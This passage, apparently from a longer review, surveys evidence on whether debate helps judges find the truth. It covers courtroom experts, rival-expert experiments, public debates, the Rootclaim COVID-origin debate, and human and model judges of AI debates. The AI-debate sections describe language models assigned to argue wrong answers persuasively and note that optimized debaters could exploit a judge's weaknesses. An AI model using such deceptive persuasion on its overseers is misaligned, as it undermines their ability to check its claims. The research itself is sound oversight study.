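The street-light salesman had no control group, because he didn't look at towns without the lights. American courts often have to deal with research that has similar flaws. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to screen scientific evidence, and pointed to cross-examination and opposing evidence as protection against any bad science they admit. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, judges, lawyers and juries all evaluate expert evidence poorly, and opposing experts and cross-examination only sometimes help jurors see flaws.

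In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no reply, some read standard testimony from an opposing prosecution expert, and some read a reply that addressed the first expert's methods. Both kinds of reply made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, whatever its quality. The Supreme Court had hoped that such replies would lead jurors to mark down only the flawed research. In signal detection terms, the jurors' response criterion shifted, but their discrimination between sound and flawed research did not improve.

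The jurors who heard an opposing expert also returned more guilty verdicts. General scepticism about experts can decide a trial if only one side depends on expert evidence. A party facing a sound expert may then gain from hiring somebody to disagree, even if the disagreement has no merit.

The opposing experts do not seem to be at fault. *Expert Evidence*, a research summary on Margaret Kovera's website, describes earlier work in which experts who were asked to testify against flawed research did identify the flaws. But the jurors could not make proper use of that criticism, and may have learned little more than that two qualified people disagreed.

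Cross-examination can do better. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that cross-examination about a missing control group helped mock jurors recognise the flaw. This may be because the answer to a specific question depends on how good the research is. Suppose the salesman brings a statistician to the council meeting, and the opponent asks him whether he looked at any town that didn't buy the lights. He has to admit that he didn't, and she can then ask how he knows that burglary wouldn't have fallen anyway. Had he compared several towns, he could have used the same question to explain why his result was sound. By contrast, a second statistician can call the study worthless whether it is or not, and a councillor who can't follow the dispute has no way to tell whether the criticism is right.

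Mentioning the flaw may not be enough, since Levett and Kovera's jurors gained nothing from an opposing expert who discussed methods. Cross-examination can get the witness with the most reason to deny the flaw to admit it, so jurors no longer have to decide whom to believe, but they still have to understand why the admission matters. In an earlier experiment, published by Kovera and two colleagues in 1999, cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to flawed methods. The comparison between these experiments is therefore only suggestive. A direct test would give jurors the same flaw in the same trial and vary only who exposed it.

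Jurors also differ in how much help they need. Kovera's summary reports that those with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, understood the problem of missing control groups better than others did. Jurors high in this trait were also the ones who overcorrected for inadmissible evidence. The trait may help people follow an argument without making them better at judging how much to adjust for evidence they have been told to ignore.

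### The limits of mock trials

A mock trial seldom has a correct answer to compare the jurors' verdict with. Researchers can check whether jurors notice that a study lacks a control group, but not whether an invented defendant was really guilty. Real trials have a similar problem, because there is no dependable record of who was guilty.

Researchers also usually write the arguments for both sides, so they decide whether the opposing expert finds the flaw. These experiments test whether jurors can use a good rebuttal, but not whether a real opponent would produce one. Experiments that use written transcripts also leave out the speaker's voice, appearance and manner, so they can't show how well jurors would resist a charming witness.

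Nobody goes to prison or loses money because of a mock trial's verdict. The Florida judges filled in a 15-minute questionnaire before a conference session. Guthrie and colleagues suspect that more motivated judges would have made similar mistakes, but they didn't test this. Participants in many jury experiments also decide alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Wistrich and colleagues cite two studies in which deliberation helped jurors disregard inadmissible evidence and one in which it increased the evidence's effect.

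### Rival experts on questions with known answers

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) replaced the court case with multiple-choice maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test, so that the correct answers were known. Each problem had two possible answers, and participants had 60 seconds to choose one. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for a blank.

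For each problem, the experimenters picked two participants at random to be the experts and showed them the answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every participant who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every participant who answered incorrectly. The other expert's gains and losses were reversed. Both were free to lie. The other participants knew that the experts had opposite incentives, but not which expert wanted them to answer correctly. They sat behind partitions, and an experimenter read out the experts' statements, so nobody could judge the experts by their voices.

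In the basic version, each expert could only name an answer. In another, they could also give reasons and reply to each other, with three turns each. They could write their own reasons or choose from a list of correct and incorrect ones. The participants read a transcript and had the usual 60 seconds to decide. This version was a small debate with a known answer, although the experts were ordinary participants with no training in maths or argument. Other versions fined the experts for lying or gave the experimenters a chance to replace false statements with true ones.

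Boudreau and McCubbins divided participants at the median of their SAT maths scores. The less skilled half scored between the 27th and 87th percentiles nationally, so many were good at maths by ordinary standards. A problem counted as difficult if fewer than half of the people working alone solved it. The table gives estimated earnings per problem in cents, on a scale where perfect answers would earn 50 and pure guesswork would earn zero.

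| Help available | Less skilled participants | More skilled participants | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Experts name an answer | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Experts pay $1 for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Experts pay $15 for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |

If nobody left a problem blank, 7 cents would correspond to 57% correct answers and 19 cents to 69%. Less skilled participants therefore did little better than chance when the experts could only name an answer. The economic models in which competition can replace sophistication assume that advocates cannot forge evidence, so this result doesn't contradict them. Here, one expert could say "a" and the other "b", and a participant who couldn't solve the problem had no way to choose between them.

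Boudreau and McCubbins describe the results of this basic condition differently in two papers on the same experiments. *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008) concluded that competition produced enough truth-telling for participants to improve their decisions. In the 2009 paper, they wrote that competition tended not to help overall, except when both experts told the truth. In that case the rivals gave the same answer, which is informative even to someone who can't do the maths.

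Letting the experts exchange reasons helped both groups much more. Less skilled participants who could read a debate earned 27 cents, more than skilled participants earned alone. The debate seems to have helped both groups about equally, and skill probably remained an advantage, since the gap between the groups was seven cents both with the debate and without any help. The figures therefore don't really support Boudreau and McCubbins's conclusion that the exchange closed the gap. They count it as closed because the estimate with the debate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero (the 95% confidence interval ran from −6 to 22 cents).

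On easy problems, participants earned 45 cents when the experts gave reasons and 25 cents when they only named an answer. On difficult problems, they earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without. Boudreau and McCubbins think the arguments about difficult problems were either too hard to follow or turned into accusations of lying. The 60-second limit probably made this worse. In this experiment, argument was most useful on problems that many people could have solved by themselves, but the main reason to use debate is to settle questions that the judge cannot answer alone.

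Fines had a larger effect on difficult problems. The $15 fine made lying unprofitable no matter how the participants answered. The $1 fine was much smaller than the $5.50 that a successful liar could typically earn, yet earnings on difficult problems rose to 36 cents. A fine can make the judge's job easier by removing the disagreement, because two experts who tell the truth will name the same answer. A fine would not do this in a debate that assigns one side the wrong answer. Fines also require somebody who can establish the truth at least some of the time.

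These amounts are rough regression estimates, which is why one exceeds the possible maximum of 50 cents. With the $15 fine, the estimates are 35 and 36 cents when Boudreau and McCubbins divide the data by skill but 53 and 40 when they divide it by difficulty, and the same set of answers can't have overall averages that far apart. Some results are also erratic. When the experimenters had a 50% chance of correcting false statements, participants lost nine cents per difficult problem. When the experimenters also fined liars $1 if they caught them, participants earned 43 cents. The exact amounts are less informative than the large benefit of reasons on easy problems and the lack of any extra benefit on difficult ones.

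## Records of public debates and of one long debate before expert judges

The maths problems in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment had an answer key, so the researchers could tell when an expert had misled somebody. Most real debates are about questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty, which have no agreed answer. The audience's vote shows which side was more persuasive, but it can't be checked against a correct answer. Records of past debates are also poor evidence about causes. If winners answer their opponents more often than losers do, the answers may have won the vote, or the winners may have had a better case, which both won the vote and made answering easier.

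### Audiences that vote before and after

In an Oxford-style debate, two teams argue for and against a motion, and the audience votes at the start and at the end. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 debates that the American series Intelligence Squared held between 2006 and 2015. Each team had two or three experts on the subject. They gave seven-minute opening statements, spent about half an hour arguing and taking questions, and closed with two minutes each.

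The team that gained more support between the two votes won. This rule partly adjusts for what the audience believed beforehand. A team that goes from 15% to 30% beats one that goes from 60% to 70%, even though the second team had far fewer people left to win over.

Zhang and colleagues looked for words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team then used at least twice. Winners used more of their opponents' words in this way than losers did. Annotators checked a sample of 50 such words and judged that both teams were discussing the same idea in 37 cases, and that the second team was challenging the first team's point in 26 of those. Using measures like this one, the researchers could predict the winner 63–65% of the time. Counting how much each team talked did no better than guessing.

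Audiences may favour the team that engages with its opponents, which is encouraging, because rebuttal is supposed to protect the judge. But the vote doesn't distinguish good rebuttals from glib ones. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", one team said that 73% of millennials had volunteered for a non-profit in 2012. The other team replied that they did it for their college applications or because their high schools required it. This reply didn't dispute the figure, and nobody in the hall could check the motives it alleged. The team that gave it won, gaining 20 percentage points to its opponents' five.

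Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate content from style in 118 debates from the same series. Their software divided each debate into about 14 topics and labelled each topic strong or weak for each side. It picked the winner 66% of the time using only features of the language, such as pronouns, questions and emotional words, and 74% of the time when it also used the strength of the topics. The difference is nine debates, and accuracy was only 68% when the initial labels were random instead of based on how often each side raised a topic.

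The software also inferred the "merits" in the title from which combinations of topic and wording went with winning, so a strong topic is one that tends to persuade audiences, even if it isn't a good reason. In Wang and colleagues' examples from the death penalty, the execution of innocent people is a strong topic for opponents, and the gory details of a murder are a strong topic for supporters. The risk of executing innocent people clearly bears on whether to keep the penalty, but gory details may only upset the audience. If so, the software is counting a rhetorical trick as content.

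A better test used three human raters who didn't know the results. They rated 44% of the winners' topics as strong, compared with 30% of the losers'. This is some evidence that the better case tends to win, although the raters may have been misled by the same things as the audience.

Winners were also better at changing the subject. Of their topic switches, 61% were to a topic that the software rated strong for them, compared with 54% for losers. In a policy debate, this may just be good judgement about what matters, but in a debate about a fact, a dishonest debater could change the subject to escape a point he was losing. The debate format that Irving and colleagues proposed would prevent this by requiring debaters to follow one line of argument to its end.

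### How far judges agree with each other

Wang and colleagues' raters often disagreed about which topics were strong. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Judging whole speeches seems to be similarly subjective. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches that IBM had collected for its tests of Project Debater, its automatic debating system. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5. Several language models agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B agreed with them slightly better. The annotators read single speeches that no opponent had answered, so they may have disagreed more than they would have about which side won a debate.

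Neither group consisted of trained competition judges, who might agree more because they learn shared standards. But training could also teach them the same mistakes, so more agreement wouldn't necessarily mean more accuracy.

### Voters who already favour one side

A panel also makes shared mistakes when its members start with the same opinions. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) studied this using 67,315 written debates and nearly 200,000 votes from debate.org. Voters awarded points for conduct, spelling and grammar, sources, and how convincing the arguments were. Many users listed their politics and religion on their profiles.

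Durmus and Cardie studied political debates between a liberal and a conservative and tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points. The voter's ideology predicted this much better than the debaters' language did.

| Information used | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common winning side | 50.9% |
| Features of the debaters' language | 59.6% |
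| Which debater shares the voter's ideology | 80.4% |
| Both | 81.8% |

The comparison is somewhat biased against the arguments. A prediction based on language is the same for everyone who votes on a debate, and these voters often disagreed, so even a perfect measure of language could have predicted only 75% of the votes. The actual measure counted things like questions, links and polite phrases, which are weak evidence of whether an argument is sound.

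The debaters' language was a better predictor among voters who had changed their minds after the debate. Durmus and Cardie looked only at these voters in debates about religion between a Christian and an atheist. Shared religion and the debaters' language each predicted which debater had convinced them 65.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for always guessing the more common winner. When the researchers included debates on every subject, text length alone was right 61% of the time, almost as often as shared religion (63%). If the longer texts were the ones that won, this may be another case of persuasion by quantity.

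Voting for your own side isn't always a failure of judgement, especially if the dispute is about values and has no right answer. The voters could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have been supporting an ally instead of judging the debate. But prior beliefs seem to matter on factual questions too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate's advantage over consultancy was 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 5% for sceptical judges.

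### A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19

The judges of one debate in 2023–24 had much better conditions than any of these audiences. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs a project called Rootclaim that tries to settle disputed questions by assigning probabilities to each piece of evidence and combining them with Bayes' rule. Rootclaim had concluded that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf was offering to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer with no experience of debating, accepted, staking a large part of his savings. He argued that the virus passed naturally from animals to people (zoonosis) at Wuhan's Huanan market.

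The fullest account is Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by a blogger who watched the whole debate and was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes.

Both sides agreed on the two judges. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford PhD and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with an MIT PhD and experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, with 15 hours spent at the debate and the rest spent checking the debaters' claims and writing a decision.

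The debate had three sessions, which covered the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to combine the evidence. The debaters shared their slides ten days before each session, the judges sent written questions, and the debaters replied in writing two days before the session. At each session, the two sides presented their arguments and then spent about three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the genetics session.

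The dispute over one early case shows why the judges needed so much time. Wilf cited a Mr Chen, who had no connection to the market and had apparently fallen ill on 8 December, three days before the first confirmed case there. Miller replied that Chen had gone into hospital on 8 December with a dental problem and caught COVID there on the 16th, as he had explained in an interview. Wilf objected that the interview was anonymous, and that whoever infected Chen had no known link to the market either. Someone who heard only the original claim would have thought it a serious problem for Miller, but after the replies it was much weaker evidence, though not worthless.

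Other disputes needed technical knowledge. Two strains of the virus, differing by two mutations, circulated early on. Deigin pointed to samples that seemed to be halfway between them, which would suggest that one strain had evolved into the other in people rather than each jumping separately from animals. Miller answered that the samples were errors made by software that fills gaps in incomplete sequences. As evidence, he noted that there were two different kinds of halfway sample, although at most one could be a real ancestor. A judge who understands sequencing can assess that reply, but most of an Oxford-style audience would have to take somebody's word for it.

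### The verdict and the judges' reasons

Both judges separately decided in Miller's favour, although either could have declared a draw. Stansifer's decision was 30,000 words long and van Treuren's was 10,000. Both judges included a Bayesian calculation but relied mainly on their overall judgement of the evidence. Van Treuren worked through the question intuitively and mathematically, and was relieved to get the same answer both ways. Stansifer doubted that such a calculation was appropriate, and said he included one only because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's at length. According to Astral Codex Ten, Miller's evidence fitted together, while Wilf's did not withstand cross-examination.

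Nobody can check the verdict against a known answer, so the nearest substitute is to compare it with the conclusions of other careful people. At around the same time, a group of forecasters with outstanding records put the probability of zoonosis at 75%, and a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists also favoured zoonosis. However, the forecasters named this debate as one of ten sources they found especially interesting, so their estimate is not fully independent of it.

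People betting on the debate's outcome initially gave Wilf's side a 70% chance of winning, but shifted towards Miller as the recordings came out. A separate betting market on the origin of the virus moved much less, from about 70% for a laboratory leak to 60%. Bettors in this second market may have thought Miller was the better debater but not necessarily right, or most of them may never have watched the debate.

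Two judges are also a very small panel. Before the debate, Miller guessed that a fair-minded judge would side with him 80% of the time, so the chance of losing both votes was 0.2², or 4%, if the votes were uncorrelated. But both judges watched the same performances, and if anything that misled one would also have misled the other, the chance was 20%.

### Rootclaim's objections

Wilf said he respected the judges but that they had made mistakes, mainly about numbers. Miller claimed that if the virus had come from a laboratory, there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the outbreak would first appear at the market. Wilf said he could have argued that the virus had a 1 in a million chance of naturally acquiring its furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it infect the human airway. He used 1 in 20 instead, to allow for errors in his own reasoning.

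If a judge takes both figures at face value and assumes that each piece of evidence was certain to appear under the other theory, the two together favour zoonosis by 10,000 to 20, or 500 to 1. If Wilf had used one in a million, they would have favoured the laboratory by 100 to 1. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides, they settled on a sort of average, which rewarded the side with the more extreme numbers.

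Overstated confidence is a rhetorical trick that works best against an opponent who is honest about his uncertainty. This is a weakness in debate, whether or not it affected this verdict. A judge can correct for it only by asking both sides how they arrived at their figures.

Wilf also disputed the assumption that a natural outbreak was certain to start at the market. He put the chance at less than 3%, which would cut the weight of the market evidence from a factor of 10,000 to under 300. The blogger had also started with a factor of 10,000, and reduced it to 500 after exchanging emails with Wilf, though he remained about 90% confident in zoonosis. Wilf's point was reasonable, but an attentive listener had not picked it up from fifteen hours of debate.

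There are several replies. The judges said that their calculations only supplemented their other reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* reports that Miller's most extreme figure, the product of about twenty separate improbabilities, was a joke at Rootclaim's expense. A judge can also be too cautious with probabilities. Someone who thinks of 100 ways the sun might fail to rise, and is only 99% sure that each won't happen, will conclude that there is a 37% chance of a sunrise.

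The figures varied so widely that they could hardly have settled the question. Six people, including both debaters and both judges, put numbers on the evidence, and their results spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Even without the debaters' figures, the results differed by a factor of 50. In a closer case, a gap that large could turn 80% confidence in one answer into more than 80% confidence in the other.

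Wilf also complained that Miller was too good at debating. Miller seemed to remember every detail of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. In his closing argument, Wilf admitted that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world, but he thought the judges had lost sight of the big picture while Miller won one small dispute after another. Wilf wanted future debates to be in writing, with more chances to hear what the judges were thinking. Astral Codex Ten sympathised with both proposals but doubted that either would have changed the result.

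A fast, fluent answer can make weak evidence look strong, and a written debate would remove that advantage. But knowing the evidence better than your opponent is not a trick, and it is a problem for a judge only when the less knowledgeable side is right and can't find the reply it needs. Wilf's worry about small disputes is harder to dismiss. Irving and colleagues want judges to treat one refuted point as decisive, which makes sense when each side has chosen the point it will be judged on. But many of the points Wilf lost were ones he thought his case didn't need.

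### What the judges had that audiences lack

An Intelligence Squared audience hears 60 to 90 minutes of argument and then votes. Its members can't stop to read a source, and only a few get to ask a question. Van Treuren and Stansifer could look up a claim, write to both sides about it, and question them again at the next session, so a debater who changed the subject could expect to be asked about it later.

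The judges' fee came to about $50 an hour and did not depend on how they voted, so it gave them no direct incentive to be right. Such an incentive would have required an answer key. Having to publish their reasons may have made them more careful, but we can't tell from two detailed decisions how they would have judged without that requirement.

A single case also can't show which safeguard mattered most, especially when the judges did their own research. They spent most of their 100 hours away from the debate, so they were partly acting as investigators and might have reached the same verdict just by reading the debaters' sources.

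Such judges would be hard to find for many other questions. They had to know enough science to follow the arguments but not have made up their minds. Astral Codex Ten points out that this would be impossible in a debate about whether the Earth is flat, because everyone competent to judge it has already decided. Wilf had also agreed to debate vaccines with Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of them, but after a year the two had still not settled on judges.

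### Experts who argue and don't converge

Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a laboratory leak an even higher probability than before. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced a similar result on a larger scale. Skilled forecasters and subject experts exchanged arguments about threats to humanity's survival, but their estimates moved only slightly closer together.

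The groups' lack of movement doesn't show that sophisticated people are hard to fool, because people who ignore every argument would look the same. When two groups disagree, at least one of them has something to learn, and a group that was good at recognising sound arguments should have changed its view if it heard any. The lack of movement therefore suggests either that few of the arguments were good or that the participants resisted good and bad arguments alike. It is also possible that both groups already knew the main arguments, or that they disagreed because of different starting assumptions that no single argument could address.

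Unlike debate judges van Treuren and Stansifer, who had no published position to protect, the participants were defending their own estimates, as Wilf was. A debate can inform a neutral judge even if it persuades neither debater.

The tournament's results can't show whether participants resisted tricks in particular or arguments in general, because the answers to its long-range questions may not be known for decades. To measure how well participants tell sound arguments from misleading ones, researchers would need to give them both kinds about questions with known answers.

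## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Most experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, and each judge hears a case for the right answer and a case for a wrong one.

### Short debates and hidden stories

The first results came from two experiments that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Both used questions from QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. One tested single-turn debates and the other two-turn debates. Neither kind made judges more accurate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). With so few turns, an opponent has little chance to rebut a misleading argument.

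Michael and colleagues used questions from the same set but allowed longer debates and recruited better debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters could quote from a science fiction story, about 28,000 characters long, that the judge never saw. The judge could comment after each round and decided when to stop, losing a few points for every extra round.

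Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy in judge accuracy (84% to 74%) was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), with 154 debates and 96 consultancies. The debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges weren't reaching their verdicts by reading most of it. Consultancies revealed more (5.8%), yet the judges did worse. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The economic models predict this for a judge who hears only one side and doesn't know what that side has left out.

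Rhetoric and style seem to have caused few of the judges' mistakes in debates. Michael and colleagues blamed them for 8% of the wrong verdicts, or about two debates. In 29% of the wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition that the judge already had. However, a researcher who reads the transcript afterwards may also miss a trick that works well.

One weakness of the comparison is that the debates began in February 2023 and the consultancies in June, and the set of debaters changed in between. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no advantage for debate, as judges were right after 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, as judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant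 defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

AI debaters did better in the next experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo argue about QuALITY stories for three rounds. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. In earlier research, people who could read the whole text scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, though Khan and colleagues selected questions that should be somewhat easier for readers.

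### What the quotation tool contributes

Both experiments showed judges which quotations were genuine, which most debates don't do. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a program marked a debater's quotation as verified if it exactly matched the text of the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues' website highlighted genuine quotations in yellow.

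In the street-light example, the tool would be like a clerk who stamps every burglary figure that really comes from police records. The salesman could still leave out the neighbouring towns, but he couldn't invent a fall in burglary. The tool prevents the kind of fabrication that worked so well on people in Costello and colleagues' experiments with conspiracy theories. It also helps the honest debater, because a judge who sees a verified quotation doesn't have to decide whom to believe about what the story says. Verified quotations thus serve as the unforgeable documents assumed in the economic models.

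Consultants had the tool as well, so it can't by itself explain why debate beat consultancy by ten points. But it may be more useful in a debate, where an opponent can search the story for the passage that contradicts a misleading quotation. To find out how much of the 88% depends on the tool, researchers would need to run the same debates without it, so that the judge had to filter out invented evidence herself.

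### More persuasive debaters

One worry about debate is that better debaters will just be better at fooling people. Khan and colleagues tested this by making their AI debaters more persuasive. In the main method, the debater wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one it predicted a judge would find most persuasive. This second model wasn't given the right answers, so it selected for persuasiveness rather than truth.

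As the debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate. Both sides argued better, but the side with the right answer improved more. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants led to worse verdicts. A plausible reason is that searching for a more convincing argument often turns up better evidence, and there is more good evidence for the right answer. A consultant defending the wrong answer also gets better at it, but no opponent rebuts its arguments.

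This is some of the best evidence for the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but the judges in this part of the study were language models. Michael and colleagues' results with human judges point the same way. When skilled people argued in place of GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, but either change could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues also optimized their debaters fairly gently, by picking the best of 16 arguments. Reinforcement learning is a stronger method and can teach a debater to exploit a particular judge's weaknesses. A program also checked both debaters' quotations.

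### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19, because people have strong views about it, whereas hardly anybody has strong views about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. They screened 650 people and chose 34 who accepted the scientific mainstream and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims such as whether home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. They argued over three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question either of them. The experiment included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

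| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges (15 points, against a statistically insignificant 5 among sceptics) because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate.

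Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the lone adviser too much. When the adviser wrongly contradicted judges who had started with the right answer, mainstream judges abandoned that answer 61% of the time (76 sessions) and sceptics 39% of the time (64 sessions). When the adviser correctly contradicted judges who had started with the wrong answer, 78% of mainstream judges and 72% of sceptics switched to the right one. Sceptics were therefore better at telling good advice from bad in this experiment, with a d′ of about 0.9 compared with 0.5 for mainstream judges, although the groups are small enough for the difference to be chance. People who distrust official accounts of COVID-19 may also distrust a chatbot, which would help them when the chatbot is wrong.

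Adding an opponent made mainstream judges less likely to be misled. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies, which have no opponent. Sceptics changed their answers in similar ways under both procedures.

The judges' initial confidence also mattered. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers from judges with low confidence, 50% from those with moderate confidence, and 33% from those with high confidence. Consultancy did slightly better with highly confident judges, correcting 42%, though the gap could be chance. Debate was better than consultancy at protecting right answers at every confidence level. Highly confident judges who started with the right answer gave it up after 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies.

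Judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as one or zero). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always answering 50%. Even after debates, judges who were more than 80% sure tended to be overconfident.

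### Debates with no text to check

The experiment by Carro and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary argument between experts. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those used in the earlier experiments. They had no hidden text and no quotation tool, and the researchers told judges not to look anything up. Each debater wrote three statements of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from experience.

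The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues first asked each person a general question about the topic, such as whether anybody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They used the answers to keep roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs. The debates were about narrower points. In one, the honest debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in 1973, and cited Concorde as evidence. The other debater claimed that the government had merely funded research and then lost interest, and replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. This appeal to common sense works only on a judge who doesn't know about Concorde or doubts what the honest debater said about it.

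| Procedure | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Accuracy in debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

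The comparison calls for caution because the people who saw debates started ten points below those who saw consultancies, so they had more room to improve. Final accuracy also differed by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The evidence that debate helped these judges is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more accurate than consultancy would have.

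Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different point after the debate, to see whether a correction would carry over to it. A judge of the Concorde debate, which was about the American ban, might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on the second question was 58.4%, almost the same as in the main experiment, but the researchers could not distinguish it from guessing.

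People with a wrong general belief about a subject gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while the accuracy of people with a right general belief rose from 62% to 70%, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. Even after three rounds in which one debater argued for the correct answer against an opponent, people who started with a wrong belief did worse than if they had guessed at random.

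Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them any more accurate. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68, but also improved accuracy. After a debate, more confident verdicts were more often right. In a larger pool of people who had seen debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those from judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident.

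### Voting and discussion

The same study provides the best measurements of what a jury adds. Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had already judged debates on their own, put them into 72 groups of three whose members had all seen the same debate, and counted the votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were significant (p = .028).

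These were the highest final accuracies in the human experiments, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the debate, not the voting. Individual judges in the larger pool were right 61% of the time after a debate. A simple majority added only about a point, whereas a majority of three would have been right about 67% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. Weighting votes by confidence turned two more of the 72 groups from wrong to right, but its advantage had been just as large before the debate, so there is little evidence that weighting made the debates more useful.

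Voting also did little to correct systematic errors, which most members of a group share. When most members had the wrong general belief, the majority was right only 19% of the time before the debate and 42% after it. A single judge with the wrong belief did about as well (44%). Groups in which most members had the right belief went from 67% to 83%.

Discussion didn't improve accuracy either. In another part of the study, about 127 people watched a debate, gave a verdict, and then discussed it online with one to three others for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate, a gain that was not significant after correction, and was 62% after the discussion. Meanwhile, their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a further version, about 105 people each talked to two language models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be chance,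 and confidence rose by five points. Discussion may therefore make a group seem more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

### Language models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models, which made more than 75,000 judgements. The table shows the results for models that were given no instructions about what to believe. Each of these models judged just under 200 debates.

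| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

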